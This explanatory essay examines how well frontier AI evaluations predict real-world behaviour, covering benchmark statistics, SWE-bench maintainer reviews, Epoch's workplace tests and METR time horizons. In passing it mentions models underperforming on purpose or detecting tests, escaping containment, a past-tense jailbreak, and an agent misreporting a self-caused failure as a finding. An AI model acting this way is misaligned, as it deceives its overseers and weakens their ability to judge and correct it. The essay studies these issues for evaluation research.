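# How quickly and accurately evaluations of frontier AI systems show how they will behave in use

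## What good feedback is, and how an evaluation produces it

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a planned test of what the model can do or tends to do. Companies that build the most capable "frontier" models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run evaluations before they release a new model, and outside testers in governments and research groups run their own. An evaluation may measure a capability, such as repairing faulty software or answering medical questions, or a propensity, such as flattering or misleading users. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

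An evaluation produces a score within hours or weeks. Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts. They want to know how much a model will help the people who use it and how much harm it will do, but the evidence for this builds up over months of use, if it comes at all. By then the developer has often moved on to another model.

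An evaluation therefore substitutes for knowledge that arrives later. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. Doctors, traders and fire officers all act, see some result and form beliefs about what works. Whether those beliefs turn into skill or misplaced confidence depends largely on the feedback their occupation provides.

### Kind and wicked environments

In the early 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever before its symptoms were plain. He thought he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and the patients he picked out did fall ill. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his examinations were spreading the typhoid he predicted, and every new case strengthened his faith in the method.

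The psychologist Robin Hogarth took this story from the medical author Lewis Thomas and used it in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes this as an environment where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it connects each outcome with the action or judgement that led to it.

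Their account compares the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply what they learned. Take a personnel manager who knows from past applicants how a test score relates to later performance, and who now uses the test on new applicants. If the new applicants resemble the old ones, experience is a sound guide, although chance adds some error. Experience misleads when the two settings differ systematically. If the firm never hired anyone with a low score, the manager cannot know how those people would have performed. The local university may have since lowered its standards, and the best candidates may no longer apply. The high scorers may have had excellent mentors who raised their performance. In the worst case, the manager judges applicants by their looks, which have nothing to do with the job.

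An AI evaluation has the same structure, with the test as the learning setting and public use as the target. A benchmark of short, tidy tasks leaves out long and untidy ones, much as the firm left out low scorers. After release, people may use a model for work that nobody tested. A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in use. Hogarth and colleagues also describe a "censorship" bias, which arises because managers notice when an employee falls short on a task but rarely learn how much more a successful employee could have done. Similarly, a benchmark on which every model scores close to 100% hides differences between the models.

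Random mismatch weakens a prediction, but a larger sample reduces it. Systematic mismatch may remain however much data a tester collects, as Hogarth and colleagues point out, so adding more questions of the same sort does little to help.

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions serve them well. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets out two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some of them detected dangerous infections before the blood tests turned positive.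 Long-range political forecasters fail the first, because large historical events are too complex to predict. An environment can be regular enough even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where skill improves the odds although the best play often loses.

A tester can get the right feedback and still be no less confident, as Kahneman's own early work shows. As a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, he used field tests and interviews to assess candidates for officer training, and he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive validity, which is how well a test result predicts the real outcome it stands for. He still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

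Good feedback on one part of a job can also make people overconfident about another part. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts often receive ample confirmation of their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", in Kahneman and Klein's words. The confidence they earn from short-term judgements spreads to long-term ones. AI developers are in much the same position, because they get evaluation scores daily but see the consequences of a system's use only later.

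### Four properties of feedback

We can judge any feedback, whether it comes from a test or from use, by four properties derived from this work.

The most obvious quality of good feedback is speed. The feedback delay is the time between a decision about a model and reliable knowledge of how that decision turned out. A short delay lets the developer connect the result with the decision and correct the next decision before it is final.

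Feedback is accurate if it measures what it appears to measure. In an evaluation, each answer must be marked correctly, and the overall score must predict how the model will behave in use (predictive validity). A test can meet the first requirement and fail the second, for instance when it marks multiple-choice answers perfectly but the answers have little bearing on the work people give the model.

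A result should also be repeatable, meaning that it recurs when someone runs the same test again. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, use "bias" for being generally wrong and "noise" for varying from one trial to the next. Noise alone can do a lot of harm. Kahneman and Klein recount a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality profiles, and a researcher then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models had no better information than the clinicians they imitated, but were almost always more accurate because they treated the same evidence the same way every time.

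The last property is stability over time. Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid when the relationships between cues and events are stable, and one of their conditions for replacing a human judge with a formula is that changing circumstances are unlikely to make the formula obsolete. Hogarth and colleagues add that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they learn the seasons. It is unclear how far a finding about one AI model holds for the next, which may have different training, tools and users.

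Feedback can have some of these properties and lack others. The typhoid physician's feedback was fairly quick and highly repeatable, but it misled him. A roulette wheel gives fast and accurate feedback after every spin, as Waters and Gobet note, but there is nothing to learn from it. They add that although nobody can make roulette predictable, people can often improve the feedback that reaches a learner. For evaluations, much of that improvement has to happen in the steps that turn a model's answers into a number.

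### The steps behind a score

Testers first decide what they want to know, then choose tasks meant to measure it. For dangerous capabilities, these tasks are indirect, because testers don't want a model to carry out a real attack. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that indicate whether it could do so, try to get the model to perform them, and take protective action if it succeeds. A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the proxy task couldn't cause the harm some other way.

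Ordinary benchmarks depend on a similar inference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score matters because it estimates how the model would do on the rest. The estimate goes wrong if the model was trained on the test questions, or if their format lets it find answers by a shortcut.

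The next part of an evaluation is the harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and limits. Building one involves many small decisions, such as how often to retry after an error and how to extract an answer from a page of text. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) lists several that a reproducible result depends on, including the exact version of the model behind the developer's interface and the code that reads its output. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which changing only the formatting shifted accuracy by large amounts, and others in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of models.

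Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, is closely tied to the harness. Weak elicitation produces false reassurance. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to draw out a model's full ability, for example by testing a version without safety training while the public gets only a monitored one. They see no clear way to justify assuming this for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that testers do not know how to draw out, or underperform on purpose.

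The tester then runs the model. Many evaluations now test agents, systems in which a model works through a series of steps with tools. A chance difference early on can change the rest of the attempt, but testers usually run each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Results varied in every set-up, even at a "temperature" of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and in theory setting it to zero makes the output fixed. The paper concludes that many published improvements are no larger than the variation from running the same system again.

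A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each attempt counts as a success. Its mistakes do not average out over many tasks. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A model that solves 20% of the tasks will then score about 27%, because the grader accepts right answers on 19% of the tasks and wrong answers on another 8%. Using ten times as many tasks would reduce the random error in the score, but the score would still be about 27%.

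Finally, the tester averages the results, usually as pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends also reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An agent with a 60% chance of success on a given task has a pass@3 of about 94% and a pass^3 of about 22%. Pass@3 is the relevant figure for a programmer who can check three drafts and keep the best, and pass^3 for someone who lets the agent act unsupervised.

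### How wide the error bar is

The average comes from a limited number of tasks, so it carries sampling error. Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. If the model succeeds with probability p on a task drawn at random from the larger population, a single result has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

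SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, here from roughly 56% to 64%. A score of 50% on 43 tasks has a standard error of about 7.6 points, and its interval runs from 35% to 65%. The tester needs four times as many tasks to halve the width of an interval.

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 2.2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 2.2 × √2, or 3.1 points, so a lead of four points could easily be luck. When both models attempt the same questions, Miller suggests a paired comparison, in which the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question. This cancels much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. If the two sets of results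 have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points.

The formula can also understate the standard error, because it assumes that questions are independent, and many benchmarks ask several about the same passage of text. Anthropic, where Miller did this work, reports that accounting for these clusters can more than triple the standard error on popular evaluations. Tripling it is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the questions, which would leave about 56 out of 500. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual method, which relies on the central limit theorem, also understates uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model succeeds on all 43 of 43 questions, the formula gives an error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 93% would do as well about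 one time in twenty.

Repeated runs help in some cases and do nothing in others. The uncertainty has two parts, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses: the agent varies between attempts at one task, and tasks vary in difficulty. With k runs of each task,

SE² = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks/k)/n

The model that scored 60% on 500 tasks might always solve the same 300 and always fail the other 200. All of the variance would then lie between tasks, and ten runs would leave the standard error at 2.2 points. If it instead had a 60% chance of solving each task, all of the variance would lie between runs of the same task, and ten runs would cut the standard error to 0.7 points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between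 tasks. It is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Clinical researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements agree.

All of this describes noise. Even a carefully calculated error bar doesn't account for leaked questions, a lenient grader or tasks unlike the work people do, so a score can have a very narrow error bar and still have little predictive validity.

### Failures too rare to test for

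Averages work well for behaviour that is common enough to count. Many of the failures that worry developers are unlikely in any one conversation, but matter because there are so many conversations.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a tester who examines a random sample of 1 million has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). To have a 95% chance, the tester would need to examine about 30 million conversations.

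Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each held one conversation a week, this failure would occur about 70 times a week. The clean sample of a million is also statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in a million, thirty times the true rate in the example.

The calculation also assumes that the tester samples from the same conversations users will have, but invented test prompts usually differ from those. Testers can find rare behaviour with far fewer attempts by attacking the model or writing prompts likely to provoke failures, but this doesn't directly measure how often those failures will happen in use. OpenAI has tried to forecast these rates, and checked its forecasts against real traffic after release.

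### What deployment teaches, and when

Once a model is in use, feedback comes through several channels, of which user ratings are the fastest. People press a button to approve or reject an answer, and a developer with many users can compare two versions within days. But the people who rate answers may differ from those who don't, and they can judge only what they can see. Someone who receives a pleasant and plausible answer to a medical question may never find out that it was wrong.

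Monitoring covers more cases. The developer runs automatic checks on production traffic, meaning users' real conversations and tasks, and the volume is large enough that the checks can catch rare events. They mostly find the kinds of problems that someone thought to look for. They also cover only the conversation itself, so they cannot show whether the user followed the advice or what happened as a result.

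Incident reports can cover those later consequences, but they depend on somebody noticing a harm, tracing it to the model and reporting it. They also don't count the cases that went well. Bengio and colleagues find that there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to tell how well developers' current safety practices work.

Randomized trials give the clearest evidence about cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results; the difference is the model's uplift. Recruiting participants, giving them time to do the work, and analyzing the results can take months. Whether that is too slow depends on how long the model remains relevant.

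Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In July 2026 it reported that GPT-4 had led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, based on Epoch AI's figures, the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change three or four times during a six-month trial that began the day a model took the lead.

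People go on using a model after a rival overtakes it, sometimes by a small margin, so a finding that takes longer than seven weeks can still protect them. The seven-week figure shows how soon a finding has to apply to a different model if it is to inform decisions about the most capable one. Feedback that takes six months can be worth waiting for when the lesson is stable, for example that patients leave out symptoms when they describe an illness, but a precise error rate for one version goes out of date much sooner.

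### Whether to learn by releasing

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in the world. Tests often overstate how useful a model will be, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. They can also understate its dangers, if the model deliberately underperforms or detects that it is being tested.

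Part of the trouble, they say, is that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. But even a sound benchmark can miss a problem. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained models further to sound warm or empathetic. The models' error rate rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. No set of tests can cover every use, either. Other researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

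One response is to release models gradually and learn from what happens. OpenAI, which calls its version of this policy iterative deployment, has argued that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn in a laboratory, and that a series of smaller steps gives society time to adapt. The findings on the evaluation gap considerably support this policy. If nobody can list the failures in advance, people will have to discover them through use, and it is better to do so with a weaker model and a limited number of users than with a stronger model released all at once. Users also make a wider variety of requests than test designers imagine.

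One opposing argument is that some failures allow no second attempt. A developer already cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, and outsiders can remove its safeguards more easily. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers accept that some future systems may be unsafe even to create, since a thief could steal the model or it could break out of its containment. Feedback from release would then come too late. They also doubt that testers will get enough practice. Testers could earn trust by forecasting the abilities of successive generations of models, but no such track record existed when the paper was written, and there may not be many generations left before models become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that regulators halt development where the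 justification is inadequate.

That argument does not rule out gradual release for ordinary faults. When an error appears in one conversation in a thousand, and the developer can detect it and restore the previous version, use provides the rapid and repeated feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Use provides almost no such feedback on rare, irreversible failures, so gradual release is safe for them only if smaller versions of the failure appear first and somebody recognises them in time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no one can yet show that such warnings will come. A record of small, promptly corrected mistakes cannot show this, because it would look the same whether or not the warnings were going to come.

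Governments face the same choice with less information than developers have. If they make a rule early, it may prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act only after the damage has occurred. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

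## SWE-bench: code that passes the tests and code that people would accept

Evaluations ought to work best for software, because a program can check code within minutes, at little cost and by the same rule every time. This is much of the appeal of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that developers have since used to compare coding models. Researchers have checked its scores by asking the software's maintainers whether they would accept the models' work, and by looking for mistakes in the tests.

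### From a bug report to a score

The tasks come from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Each project keeps its code in a repository, where users open "issues" to report bugs or ask for features. A developer who wants to resolve an issue submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for the code, then merge the patch into the project, request changes or reject it.

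The benchmark uses issues that a person has already fixed. The harness restores the repository to its state before the fix, gives the model the text of the issue and lets it edit the code. It then runs unit tests, which are short programs that each check one behaviour of the software. Some of these tests, which the model doesn't see while it works, fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. Others already pass on the old code, and they check that the model's patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

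SWE-bench grades a model's code by running tests, so nobody has to read the code. *Research Update*, published by the research organisation METR in August 2025, notes that such tests run quickly and that testers can reuse them on each new system. The feedback is therefore fast and, apart from chance in the agent's behaviour, repeatable. Its accuracy depends on whether the project would also want a patch that passes the tests.

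### What the maintainers accepted

METR first studied this on 18 tasks from two large repositories. The tasks came from its earlier trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed the human developers' tests on 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches and judged none ready to merge.

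Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers took to do an average task from scratch. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had gaps in their documentation. The exercise was rough, because the reviewers didn't maintain the projects and knew they were reading a model's work.

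In March 2026 METR published a larger study that used SWE-bench Verified itself. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on all 500.

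The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch, though some may have guessed. They worked in GitHub, where they normally review code. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason and estimated how close it was to being ready. They saw the same issue several times with patches from different models, so METR checked whether repetition made them stricter or more lenient and found no sign of either.

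The human patches provided a baseline. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although every one had once been good enough for the project. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being ready, which suggests that many of the disagreements were about finishing touches. A model as good as the original developers could therefore expect about 68% from this panel, and METR divides by that figure:

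adjusted acceptance rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score after the adjustment (standard error 2.7 points), and 34.9 points below it before. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarises this as roughly half of the test-passing patches being unfit to merge, though the share is a little over 40% on the adjusted averages.

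The 24.2-point gap is nine times its standard error, so chance in the choice of patches cannot explain it. But that standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is a 68% rate on only 47 human patches. The baseline has a standard error of 6.8 points, so its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and 81%. The gap would be about 16 points with the lower baseline and about 30 with the higher one. The maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests in either case, but the size of the gap is less certain than its standard error suggests.

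The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer judged the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the larger gap there is due to the project's higher standards or that maintainer's.

### Why they said no

Many of the rejections were for code quality, for example because the patch was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some rejected patches fixed the issue but broke other code, and others did not fix it at all, even though they had passed tests meant to catch these failures.

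The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

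To check whether the maintainers were just being too strict, METR tried a lower standard, which counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests and a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. The models still scored roughly half what they did on the automatic tests alone.

The study's evidence on the trend is much weaker and doesn't show whether the gap is growing. Automatic scores rose faster than acceptance rates by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error is 5.5, so this could be chance. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at release are compared. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than automatic scores.

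METR qualifies its main result by noting that each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers were also judging old issues without the automatic checks that normally accompany a review. One condition helped the models: METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four test-passing patches from the 2025 exercise. METR thinks better prompts would probably fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models can't write acceptable code.

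If a better prompt would close the gap, the study understates what the models can do with good elicitation. But someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that the model can resolve 60% of real issues will still overestimate what they will get from an ordinary set-up.

One reason to expect such a gap is that developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a program can check. METR suggests that models may therefore improve faster at checkable work than at, say, writing clear documentation. METR finds it somewhat unlikely that AI programmers need tidy code and documentation less than people do, even though they can memorise more and work faster, because both seem to help any project as it grows.

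The maintainers' judgments also came much later than the score. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, about half a year before the results. METR warns that more recent models might perform differently.

### Mistakes in the tests themselves

METR's study shows that tests can pass code that people would not accept. OpenAI examined the opposite error, where a test rejects correct code. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. For example, a test might require a particular function name that isn't in the issue.

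OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. This is hard to avoid when the issues and the human fixes are public. Even a model that has not memorised a fix may be able to look it up. In the 2025 exercise, the agent found the human patch on GitHub several times, and METR excluded those runs.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks with a high failure rate. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But a model can still pass one by happening to choose the name the test expects, or by having seen the answer. So near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly reflect better memory of the tasks.

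These flaws could also affect METR's result, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work, but the sample was small and not random. If 16% of METR's tasks had flawed tests, and every model failed all of them with patches as good as the human ones, the average gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8. This extreme case shows how much the tests' rejection of good patches could offset their acceptance of bad ones, though METR's check suggests that the real correction is much smaller.

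Newer and harder benchmarks have had similar trouble. In September 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, uses expert authors and questions with definite answers, but in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

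Checking a benchmark score can take a year or more, even when producing it takes an afternoon. SWE-bench Verified had been public for about 18 months when OpenAI published its audit. The interval was about ten months for SWE-bench Pro and 19 for FrontierMath, which came out in November 2024. Individual users may have noticed particular mistakes sooner, but it took this long for anyone who could fix or abandon the benchmark to report how common the mistakes were.

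The delay is partly because broken tasks are hard to notice while models are weak. A model that scores 40% on SWE-bench Verified fails 300 tasks. If those include all 82 flawed tasks, the tests are at fault for only 27% of its failures, and the natural conclusion is that the model isn't good enough yet. A model that scores 80% fails only 100 tasks. If the same 82 are among them, flawed tests cause most of its failures, and anyone who reads through the failures will soon see the pattern.

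Errors in the model's favour don't stand out in this way. People have little reason to look at code that passes the tests, and METR had to pay maintainers to review it.

Epoch AI now reviews other organisations' benchmarks as well as its own. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of a batch of eight in October, Epoch verified one, rated three as flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

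### Giving models a real job

Another way to avoid the weaknesses of automatic tests is to give a model a real job and judge the result as an employer would. Epoch AI did this with its own staff's work in a first round in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that the models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

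*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch marked the models' work against the criteria it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still a failing mark. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work had it come from a person, and the models may have met mostly the easier criteria.

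A model's average score across criteria can look respectable even when almost none of its work is usable. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet all ten only about 60% of the time. If the chance is 65% per criterion, that falls to about 1%. Real criteria are not independent, since careful work tends to be good throughout, but a separate benchmark shows the same pattern. AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks drawn from long office projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model tested, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

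In Epoch's test, models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues point out that the set-up was at fault. People make much the same mistake when they read a broken benchmark task as a model's weakness.

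OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 and made strong claims about its ability to do professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. On another benchmark, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts.

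In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch published the same month, Hong (2026) tested these two new models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None of the six met the standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index.

OpenAI's claims and Epoch's verdict can both be right. The lead on Agents' Last Exam is on a measure that gives partial credit, so a model can score higher without completing any more assignments to a standard an employer would accept. Answering a question about a spreadsheet correctly five times out of five is a sign of reliability, but it is a narrower task than deciding which question to ask.

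Epoch's approach also has weaknesses. The October round had only 11 tasks, and a model that could do 24% of such tasks would fail all 11 about one time in twenty. A single research organisation did the work and set the standard. As in METR's study, the models could not ask for comments and try again, although most people use them that way.

The choice of tasks also creates a selection effect. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps retiring tasks once models can do them, "no model meets the standard" will remain true of the remaining tasks even as models do more of the work. It would be useful to publish the number of retired tasks beside the scores.

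Still, human judgement of realistic work doesn't have to take half a year. Epoch's November test produced results within two weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, though with a much smaller sample than SWE-bench Verified.

### Do benchmarks at least rank models correctly?

A defender of benchmarks can still argue that models' ranking matters more than their exact scores. If automatic tests overstate every model's performance to a similar degree, the best model will still come first. METR itself says that people can still use benchmarks to compare models.

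The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard, as judged by people. Its researchers tried replacing these people with an AI judge. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judge scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, but ranked the models in the right order.

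That order was fairly fragile, however. The human judges passed 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The AI judge inflated GPT-5.5's score by a larger factor, which reduced Claude Opus 4.8's lead from about a third to roughly a tenth. If it had overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of three and a half, the order would have reversed.

Some of the models METR studied probably rank differently by the automatic tests than by the maintainers' decisions. The three newest models had similar test results, passing 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks. But when METR used the same results to estimate the length of task each model could complete half the time, GPT-5 came second of the five models by the tests and tied for last by the maintainers' decisions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more than a year older. METR considers these estimates less stable than those in its original study of task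 length, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrower range of lengths. But GPT-5's low rank by the maintainers' decisions is consistent with their complaints about its code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first by both measures. On this evidence, a benchmark can reliably distinguish a much better model from a much worse one, but it can't reliably rank models whose scores are close.

The ranking of models also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. The two models tied on Epoch's own work in October.

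Even a correct ranking only helps a company choose between models. To decide whether a model can work unsupervised, the company needs to know how often its work will be good enough. Claude Fable 5 came first on the Remote Labor Index with a score of 16.1%, so a client who chose it because of its rank would have had to reject its work on about five projects in six.

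## METR's time horizon: how much a result moves when the method changes

A benchmark percentage gives a company little idea of how large a job it can safely hand to a model. METR, which ran the study of SWE-bench patches, has a more informative measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

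METR's chart of these figures has persuaded many people that AI is advancing exponentially, and newspapers have compared it to Moore's law. But nobody can observe a time horizon directly, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR has to estimate it, and the estimate depends on the tasks, the human completion times, the shape of the fitted curve and the marking.

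### From human times to a curve

METR first times people on each task. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are contractors with about five years' experience on average in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They mostly get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and try to finish quickly. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.

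METR then has an agent attempt every task six times, and a program marks each attempt. A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent takes. The agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

Suppose a tester has ten tasks at each of five lengths, so that the agent makes 60 attempts at each length:

| Time a person needs | Successes out of 60 | Success rate | Odds of success |
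|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 20 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 12 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds halve each time the task length doubles. METR fits a logistic curve, which assumes a regular pattern of this sort. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α represents how capable the agent is, and β represents how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. With t in hours, the table gives α = ln 4 (about 1.39) and β = ln 2 (about 0.69). At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β = 2, and the horizon is 2², or 4 hours.

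Real results are never this neat, so METR uses logistic regression to find the best-fitting values of α and β. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, because an agent that can do one can often do the others.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five. In the example it is 1 hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon, because the odds of success have to rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which takes two halvings of the task length.

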